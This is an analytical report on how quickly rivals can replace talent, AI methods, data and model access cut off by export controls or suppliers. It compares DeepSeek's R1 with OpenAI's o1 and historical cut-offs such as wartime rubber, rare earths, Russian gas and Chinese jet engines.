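In October 2022 the United States tried to cut Chinese chipmakers off from American expertise as well as American machines. A new rule from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. This part of the rule took effect on 12 October, five days after the first of the new restrictions on chipmaking equipment, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022).

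Companies reacted within days. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research began withdrawing employees, or prepared to withdraw them, from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of storage chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) said that the toolmakers had pulled support staff from nearly all the Chinese chipmakers they served, including SMIC and CXMT. Fortune (2022) reported that ASML told its American staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers, and that the Chinese toolmaker Naura told employees with US nationality to stop working on research projects.

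This was partly caution, because companies were still working out what the rule meant. YMTC asked employees with American citizenship or green cards to leave, but the US government later let some Americans keep working for Chinese chip companies, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*.

The rule also affected Chinese companies whose senior staff had become American citizens while working in the United States. One was AMEC, a Shanghai maker of chipmaking equipment founded by Gerald Yin. Two of its American executives gave up their posts as "core technical personnel", reducing that group from nine people to seven, but both remained employees, according to Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*. AMEC said its business was operating as normal. By January 2026 Yin, aged 82, had renounced his American citizenship and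 become a Chinese national again, according to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). Caixin mentions the resulting tax bill but not his motive, so his decision may have had nothing to do with the rule. His case still shows that an engineer can escape the rule by changing citizenship.

A larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover most of the people a Chinese fab might hire. Liang is Taiwanese, for example, and American law doesn't place comparable restrictions on Korean or Japanese engineers working in China. In August 2023, ten months after the rule took effect, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. SMIC had been working on that process for years, so the phone is weak evidence about how much losing American staff slowed the company. The same package of rules also restricted machines, so the two effects are hard to separate. But losing the staff clearly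 didn't stop production. Losing people who service foreign machines is probably more serious than losing American managers.

### Visas, exit permits and pay

The United States has also made it more expensive for its own companies to hire foreigners. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which American employers use to bring in skilled workers. A federal judge upheld the fee that December. It doesn't generally apply to foreign graduates who are already in the United States and switch from a student visa. A laboratory that offers researchers millions of dollars can easily pay the fee, but a university or a small start-up may not be able to. China, by contrast, introduced a visa in October 2025 for young science and technology graduates, who can apply without a job offer. There is little public evidence so far that either change has led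 many AI researchers to move.

China also restricts who may leave. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By May 2026 some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officials chose people by how important they judged them to be, not only by rank or employer. In September they extended the requirement to some executives' spouses and children, according to a later Bloomberg article cited by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. Regulations in force since 15 September also let the state stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

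These limits can keep trained researchers in China, but they also give others a reason to leave before becoming important enough to restrict, and they may deter researchers abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*) that China had done a "very good job" of bringing its researchers home, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". Nobody has published figures on departures or returns since the limits began, so it isn't clear whether they keep more researchers in China than they drive away or deter from returning.

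Companies have weaker tools than governments. California, where several leading laboratories have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Employers there mostly rely on high pay and shares granted over several years to keep staff. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing employees to stay out of the industry for up to a year. Chinese law allows such restrictions for up to two years. These contracts can delay one researcher's move, but a rival can still hire other people.

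Money doesn't reliably keep people either. At least two of the researchers Meta hired in 2025 were back at OpenAI within about a month, according to press reports. Offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars suggest that the companies making them can't quickly find anyone else with the same experience. Such people may be few, but as long as several companies compete for them, a laboratory that loses one can usually hire another. Departing staff also take ideas with them, which helps their new employer even if they don't stay long.

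### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Most Chinese researchers do not seem to need training in the United States, which limits the lasting harm Washington could do to China by refusing them visas. The most detailed evidence comes from *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a Hoover Institution study by Zegart and Johnston (2025) of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. They used OpenAlex, a public database of research publications, to trace where each person had worked or studied, and found known affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only Chinese affiliations. Only 49 had ever been affiliated with an American institution, and 31 of those had spent just a year in the United States.

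In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that covered seven DeepSeek papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known histories, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had only Chinese affiliations, nearly the same share as in the first study. Another 80, or about 30 per cent, had some American affiliation, compared with 24 per cent in the first study. So DeepSeek's authors have not become more likely to be trained only in China as their number has grown. Only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had exclusively Chinese careers, which makes this core team more international than the whole group.

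The database probably makes some mistakes with names. The 2025 study lists Liang Wenfeng, the name of DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who had moved back and forth between China and the United States, but the founder studied in China and by most accounts never studied or worked abroad. The study also gives some authors current affiliations with American hospitals and medical companies, which seems unlikely for people building language models. If the database has merged people with the same name, the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 per cent. It could also be lower, because the database might miss the time abroad of someone who took a degree there without publishing anything. Some of the listed authors labelled data or worked on business and compliance, so the figures don't describe only top researchers.

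Zegart and Johnston also stress that most of those with American experience went back to China. But they studied people who had written papers for a Chinese company, a group that inevitably included many who had returned and few who had stayed abroad. A Carnegie Endowment study published in 2025 followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been working at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions. So the United States keeps many of the Chinese researchers it attracts, but China can still staff a leading laboratory mostly with people who never went there.

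China already has most of what it needs to replace AI researchers. An American ban on Chinese students would deprive DeepSeek of some of its most-cited people, since those with American experience averaged 4,108 citations in the 2026 count. But the company could hire from thousands of graduates of Chinese universities as the effects of the ban emerged. Chinese universities can't supply EUV specialists in the same way, because hardly anyone outside ASML and its suppliers has built a production machine and can teach students how.

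### Will AI reduce the number of people needed?

If AI systems take over more of the research, a rival might need fewer people and could replace them sooner. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work, so the 26 per cent doesn't show that the company could do without a quarter of its researchers.

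## How long does it take to rediscover an algorithm or catch up with a model?

A well-equipped AI developer can usually work out a rival's secret method within a year, and often within a few months, once it has seen that the method works. Matching a particular model also tends to take months. The best open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed ones did four to seven months earlier. But a developer that learns every important idea may still never catch up with the leaders, because it may lack the chips to use those ideas and the leaders keep improving.

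### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in AIME, an exam for strong American high-school maths students, while the company's GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. The early version released to customers solved 45 per cent.

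OpenAI disclosed that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training software rewards the good attempts. It also said that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. It didn't say how it calculated the rewards, which problems it used or how much computing power it spent. Its December system card (OpenAI, 2024) gave the same general description. OpenAI showed users only a summary of each chain of thought and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that the company didn't want rivals to train on o1's reasoning.

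Much of what a rival needed was already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models do better when prompted to reason in steps, and developers routinely used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024. Press reports in November 2023 about Q*, an OpenAI project in mathematical reasoning, had also provided a hint.

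DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online in November 2024. It released the finished R1 and a description of its method on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company started with V3-Base, a model that it had trained only to predict text. It gave this model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding exercises with tests. For each problem the model produced 16 answers, and each answer earned a reward r for being correct and for following a set format. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

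A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The software makes the model more likely to give answers with a positive A and less likely to give the others, and it limits how far the model can change in one step. The older method, PPO, usually needs a second model to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing power.

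Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning, yet its answers grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 using several thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

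Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the R1 stage cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. DeepSeek has published little about its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?* calls the disclosure of R1's training data opaque and the work hard to reproduce.

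The biggest uncertainty is how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on their outputs. DeepSeek's researchers told peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. They conceded that the base model was trained on data from the web, which contains plenty of text generated by other companies' models.

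If DeepSeek did rely on OpenAI's outputs, R1 only shows how quickly a rival can catch up when it has some access to the original model. The method does seem to work without that access. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, R1-Zero needed no reasoning examples, and within days of R1's release a group at Berkeley had reproduced the effect in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle. It's harder to say how much of R1's final quality, if any, came from OpenAI's outputs.

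The four months also leave out work DeepSeek had already done. If its serious effort began by February 2024, when it published GRPO, the replacement time was at least 11 months. DeepSeek would have had a head start of about seven months when o1-preview appeared, leaving a leverage window of about four months.

### How a withheld idea gets out

Alibaba and Google also released reasoning models before the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. These companies may have been working on it independently, but they learned from the announcement that it was worth a large investment. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

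A rival can sometimes infer a method from a product and a few public details. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, demonstrated AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first described its design only in outline. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on an accuracy measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much computing power.

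Staff also take ideas with them when they change employers, and sometimes people steal them. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI hardware and software.

Once one developer publishes a method, it is no longer secret from anyone. After DeepSeek released R1's method and weights, a developer that had made no progress on reasoning could start from DeepSeek's work, so OpenAI's secret lasted only until the first capable rival chose to publish. The leading laboratories also read such papers and benefit from their rivals' ideas.

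Copying still takes time and computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with much less computing power than the leading American ones, used far more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs. They evidently could not learn everything they needed from other companies' work.

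### Distillation

A rival can gain some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's outputs, which is called distillation, without learning how the developer produced those abilities. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using about 800,000 examples. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, close to R1's 79.8, but the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9.

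In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text), as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have obtained 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1.

Outsiders can't easily check whether one company trained its models on another's outputs. Some compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, and on that evidence DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on data from DeepSeek.

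Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a rival needs severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A rival also has to do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

Distilled models may also be weaker in some fields than in others. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, although it was the best open-weight model they had tested. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. American developers restrict what their models will do in this field, so there may be fewer useful outputs to copy. To prevent distillation altogether, a developer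 can keep its best model for itself or selected customers.

### How long have other discoveries stayed secret?

People often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus and the telephone. They argued that an invention becomes likely once its components exist and enough people want it. Reasoning models fit this argument, since by 2024 several companies had strong base models, reinforcement learning and a reason to combine them.

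Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined how far apart such discoveries were in 264 cases. Merton reported in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that the discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and ten years or more apart in about a third. Merton thought that most discoveries would happen more than once if researchers didn't abandon a problem on hearing that somebody else had solved it.

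These figures are only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts. The lists leave out ideas that nobody found again, and critics such as the economist Jacob Schmookler objected that the lists count similar inventions as identical. Many of the first discoverers had published their work, so a long gap may mean only that the second discoverer had not read it.

Cryptography offers closer parallels because the first discoverers kept their work secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA in 1973, and three researchers at MIT found it again in 1977. IBM engineers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, by 1974, but academics did not publish it until about 1990. Those secrets lasted roughly 4 and 16 years, whereas o1's lasted a few months.

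Outsiders didn't know GCHQ or IBM had found anything, whereas OpenAI put o1 on sale. Far more people also work on AI today than worked on academic cryptography in the 1970s. An AI developer might keep a method secret for years if it used the method only internally, but then it couldn't earn money by selling the resulting models.

### What the lag figures measure

Most of the recent data measure how far one group of models trails another. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a separate estimate in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table also includes three figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

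| Comparison | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI's general index | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Epoch AI's general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, July 2026 | AISI's cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
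| Open and closed models, September 2026 | Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | about 7 months |
| Open and closed models, October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

To get the four-month figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This standard is generous because an open model can count as caught up even if its estimated score is slightly lower. If its estimated score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

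The true gap may be larger, because Epoch AI's index leaves out unreleased closed models. Open models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers put more effort into the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

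AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each require a specific skill, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warns against applying the new range beyond cyber capabilities, or assuming that open models will soon match the large improvements that closed models made in April 2026.

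Epoch AI has also measured how long each model stays at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. Any higher score counts as a change of leader, even if the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful.

The seven weeks don't measure how long a company stays ahead, because a company often overtakes itself. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the full o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI therefore held the lead for

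96 + 98 = 194 days

or more than six months, until the day in March 2025 when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. R1 came out during that time but did not take the lead. The seven-week figure makes OpenAI's advantage in reasoning look shorter than it was, though even a short lead may be enough for some purposes.

Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI advantages "evaporate in months", noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. But a small gap in scores can still take months to close, and scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. The average seven-month lag between Chinese and American models supports Abiri's view that any one capability spreads quickly, though it doesn't show that the overall lead has disappeared.

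### Why a lag is not a rediscovery time

Published lag figures measure only how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from another index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. The 3.4-month lag didn't show when an open model would reach 60.

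A model's score depends on chips and data as well as algorithms. Suppose a rival understands a new method on the day of its release, then needs three months to train a model and another month to test it. The lag is four months, although rediscovery took no time. Another rival might reach the same score in the same time by using more chips, without ever finding the method.

Equal scores also don't mean that two models are equally useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release. They think that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, released in 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay for. If they are right, open models took much longer to become useful for this work than R1's scores suggested.

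### When secrets last longer

The case for longer-lasting control is that a frontier developer has many small secrets as well as a few large ones. It may know how to filter a certain kind of data, which settings make a large training run unstable and which promising ideas don't work. Suppose that a rival looks for k such secrets at the same time and needs an average of m months to find each one. If its chance of success doesn't change from month to month, the expected time to find them all is

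m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

If the rival needs an average of 6 months to find any single secret (an invented figure), it needs about 18 months to find ten and 27 months to find fifty. But it finds half of the fifty in about 4 months and 45 of them in about 13. Because the last few take longest, a large collection of secrets gives lasting protection mainly if a rival needs nearly all of them. The leader will also discover new ones in the meantime. That would explain why Chinese models can stay months behind even though each important idea seems to spread quickly.

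A rival may also learn an idea but have too few chips to benefit much from it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the most important improvements save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. One was the change from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which most language models now use. Better algorithms made training tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers that kept increasing their computing power to stay at the frontier, but smaller developers gained much less.

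*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how this changes the value of an algorithm. The usual model is

C = A × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. A rival with A = 1 and T = 1 that obtained algorithms with A = 10 would become ten times as capable. In the extreme case where better algorithms are useless without more computing power, the formula could instead be

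C = min(A, T)

and the same rival would gain nothing until it had more chips. Reality is presumably somewhere in between, since DeepSeek did very well with far less computing power than the American leaders.

Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that algorithms had made a negligible difference, if any, to how quickly models improve with scale. It fitted a statistical model to results from many published models, which may not separate the effects of individual innovations well. Gundlach and colleagues studied particular innovations, so their result seems the better guide to what a rival would gain by copying one.

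They also think a shortage of chips makes such ideas harder to discover. A developer that can only run small experiments may reject a method whose benefits appear at larger scales. Export controls on chips could therefore make algorithms take longer to replace too, even if no one tried to keep the algorithms secret.

### Data and access to models

Public text is the easiest data to replace. The non-profit Common Crawl gives away a large archive of web pages, and a well-funded developer can collect more within months. Website owners increasingly block or charge AI companies, but they can't withdraw copies that developers already have.

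Private records of how people use a product are harder to replace because a newcomer first needs users. The newcomer can win users gradually, pay people to produce similar data, or buy a company that already has users.

Reasoning models also need training environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to check the result, such as a faulty program and a set of tests. Specialist companies sell them, and AI models can now help make them. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had automatically generated more than 1,800 environments for its V3.2 model. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to replace a full collection, but DeepSeek's result suggests months rather than years.

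A supplier can also refuse access to a finished model. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI, and its new owner also develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, which gave Cursor about 11 weeks.

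Cursor already offered models from several suppliers and had one of its own, so 11 weeks was probably enough to move users to a substitute. By this report's rule, the leverage window would then be zero. Some customers might still have left because they preferred OpenAI's models. A supplier can also give much less notice. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a similar company, less than a week's warning before cutting most of its direct access to Anthropic's models, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

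If all the leading developers refused a customer at once, the customer could still download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips within days. Switching would set the customer back by about four to six months, as measured by the general index.

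## How well have past estimates of replacement time held up?

Past estimates have been both too long and too short. Countries that could buy a replacement, or build one using a method already in use elsewhere, took about as long as forecasters expected, and sometimes much less. But China, which had to learn to make jet engines, took about three times as long as expected to start producing a design it had bought from Britain.

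### Two theories of what a cut-off does

Britain depended on imported food but got through the Napoleonic War and two world wars without famine. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the American economist Mancur Olson explained this by arguing that no good is essential in itself. Every good has some vital uses and some trivial ones, and people who lose part of their supply give up the trivial ones first. They also produce more of the good themselves or find substitutes. According to VoxEU, British food imports had fallen by 1942 to half their rate in the first months of the Second World War, yet the calories eaten per person hardly changed.

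Olson found the same thing in Germany. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which had about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity. German war production barely suffered, because manufacturers had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings worked as well.

His argument has limits, which he acknowledged, and a simple inequality shows where they lie. Suppose that a cut-off removes a share s of a country's supply, that new sources and substitutes restore a share r, and that a share u was going to uses people can give up. Vital uses go short only if

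s > r + u

A country that loses 50 per cent of its supply and can do without 30 per cent needs to replace only 20 per cent to get through the worst of the shortage. Leverage over it can therefore end long before it has replaced everything it lost. But Germany had little fuel it could do without in 1944, when it lost Romania's oilfields and Allied bombers wrecked its synthetic fuel plants. By December its army was counting on captured Allied fuel for an offensive.

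Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, are much less optimistic about replacing advanced weapons. Many scholars of international relations assume that a latecomer can catch up cheaply by copying what works. The Gillis argue that this requires an industry good enough to use foreign designs, and know-how that spreads easily, and that complexity has made both rarer. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Among n components there are

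n(n − 1) / 2

pairs that might interfere with each other, or about 125,000 pairs for 500 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of those pairs never come near each other, but engineers have to find the ones that clash. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a spy or defector could pass on only a fraction of what they knew.

The Gillis compare two attempts to copy a rival's weapon. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, even though the German navy had held back research on turbines and long-range gunnery. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and twenty years later its J-20 was still inferior to the American F-22. The Diplomat (2019) objected that export controls and intellectual property law probably also slow China down, in which case complexity is only part of the explanation.

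### American rubber after 1942

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled nearly all the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. The United States lost 97 per cent of its natural rubber, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). An early *Time* article had reported that experts were confident they could mass-produce synthetic rubber within 24 months, for an investment of $100 million to $200 million.

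The government eventually built 51 synthetic rubber plants for about $700 million. In September 1942, Conant, Compton and Baruch told President Roosevelt in *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (1942) that production could total 425,000 tons by the end of 1943, but that delays of as little as 120 days could cut this to less than half. The lower estimate proved right. The plants delivered less than half of the 400,000 tons planned for 1943, and output approached its targets only in 1944.

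That was about two years after the cut-off, as Time's experts had hoped, but the work had begun earlier. Standard Oil of New Jersey had discussed a programme with the army and navy in 1939, and planners had settled its basic design by November 1940. Jesse Jones, who controlled much of the government's lending, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he thought it was a waste of money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building plants for butadiene, the hardest ingredient to supply.

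The country survived on its stockpile, which peaked at 634,152 long tons in April 1942. At the 1941 rate of consumption it would have lasted

634,152 / 781,259 ≈ 0.8 years

or less than ten months. With a trickle of imports, it lasted until the end of the war, because the government cut consumption. It imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and rationed petrol nationwide to save tyres, although the country as a whole had plenty of petrol.

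Olson's theory explains how Americans stretched the stockpile, but some uses had no good substitute. Aeroplane tyres needed natural rubber, and manufacturers had to blend some into almost everything else. The blends took up to a third more labour to process. Synthetic rubber sold for 36 cents a pound, according to Time, while natural rubber had averaged closer to 10 cents in peacetime. Officials forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust the natural rubber in 1946.

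Other replacements did much worse. Planners expected 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 and got 32,800. Congress also paid for plantations of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but the shrub takes four years to mature, and farmers ploughed most of it under before it yielded much.

American Affairs calls the synthetic rubber programme one of the most successful American industrial policies ever and says the plants cost about a third as much as the Manhattan Project. Field adds two years of running costs and gets a total of more than $2 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project. He calculates that buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost $780 million.

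### Rare earths and Russian gas

In September 2010, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and Japan got about 90 per cent of its supply from China. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) cites estimates that prices rose tenfold.

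Five months earlier, the U.S. Government Accountability Office had reported that rebuilding an American supply chain might take up to 15 years. Japan found another supplier much sooner. In 2011 a state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company that had already begun mining. Lynas's refinery in Malaysia started production in 2013, and within a decade China's share of Japan's supply had fallen to about 60 per cent.

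But Lynas did not produce separated dysprosium, a heavy rare earth that helps magnets withstand heat, until 2025. So the American estimate of 15 years, though made for a different country, was far too long for light rare earths and about right for heavy ones. The replacement was also fragile. Prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, which had revived the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015.

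Europe replaced much of its Russian gas faster than its governments had planned. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 per cent in 2021 to about 15 per cent by 2023. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said the country could be largely independent of Russian gas by the middle of 2024. Russia stopped deliveries through the main pipeline to Germany at the end of August 2022. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas that December, less than ten months after announcing that it would build terminals, and got through the winter without rationing.

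Europeans paid heavily for this. The wholesale price of gas briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022, more than ten times its usual level before the crisis. Consumption fell by about 13 per cent that year, partly because factories cut production and the weather was mild. Europe also outbid poorer countries for cargoes, which passed some of its shortage on to them. Pakistan, for example, suffered power cuts. A rival can do the same only if it is rich and the input is for sale. Europe also didn't replace all of its Russian gas, and Russia still supplied roughly an eighth of the EU's gas imports in 2025.

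### Huawei's phone chip

In May 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that used American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence. In August Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said the company's next Kirin phone processor would probably be its last high-end one. TSMC, which manufactured Huawei's best designs, stopped shipping to it in September. In August 2023, three years after Yu's prediction, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, whose Kirin processor SMIC had made on its 7 nm process.

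SMIC had begun long before the cut-off, so a three-year count that starts there leaves out earlier work. Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) traces the national chip fund to 2014, when it raised roughly $20 billion, with another $32 billion in 2019. Liang Mong-song claimed in his resignation letter, three months after TSMC's last shipments, that SMIC already had a 7 nm process. Counting from 2014 gives nine years, though much of the early money achieved little because Chinese companies preferred foreign chips, which were better and cheaper. The cut-off removed that choice, giving SMIC a customer it might not otherwise have had.

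SMIC also didn't restore what Huawei had lost. TSMC had made the 2020 Kirin on a 5 nm process, and the 2023 chip was less advanced. The research firm TechInsights found in late 2025 that even SMIC's newer N+3 process fell well short of 5 nm density. Before the 2023 chip came out, Huawei had sold its Honor phone brand, and the company's revenue had fallen by 29 per cent in 2021. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for comparable chips.

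### China's jet engines

In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey fighter engine. According to *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues), people expected China to start production in about 10 years, but it took about 30. China began developing its most advanced engine, the WS-15, in the late 1990s and first flew it on a J-20 in 2022. Chinese engines lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones.

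This case partly answers The Diplomat's objection about export controls, because China struggled with the Spey even though Rolls-Royce wanted China to have it. Western governments restricted arms sales after 1989, but Britain let Rolls-Royce keep exporting Spey engines for a time. Holderness and colleagues blame China's difficulties on a shortage of experienced engineers and production managers. Chinese agents stole manufacturing secrets from Western companies, but Chinese engine makers couldn't make good use of them and still needed imported machine tools for the most difficult parts.

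The 30 years probably overstate how long a serious effort would take. China was poor in 1976, and its heaviest spending came much later. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that China had invested more than $20 billion in engines over the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests. China has since met the lower standard of being able to keep building J-20s without Russian engines. By 2021 it was fitting them with an older domestic engine, the WS-10.

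The table puts these cases side by side and adds the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

| What the rival lacked | Expected time | Actual time | Standard reached | Cost or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural rubber, United States, 1942 | 2 years | about 2 years from the cut-off, over 3 from the first plan | volume, but blended with natural rubber | over $2 billion |
| Chinese rare earths, Japan, 2010 | up to 15 years (for the United States) | about 3 years for light ones, 15 for the first heavy ones | partial; China kept about 60 per cent | up to tenfold prices |
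| Russian gas, Europe, 2022 | Germany: about 2 years | Germany: under 1 year; most of the EU's supply in under 2 | most of the supply | more than tenfold prices at the peak |
| TSMC's chips, Huawei, 2020 | no high-end successor | 3 years from the cut-off, up to 9 from the start | 7 nm, after losing 5 nm | revenue down 29 per cent in 2021 |
| Spey jet engine, China, 1976 | about 10 years | about 30 years | production of an old design | short engine life |
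| Atomic bomb, Soviet Union, 1945 | from 3 or 4 years to 20 | 4 years | first test | had a spy's description |

### What separates the fast cases from the slow one

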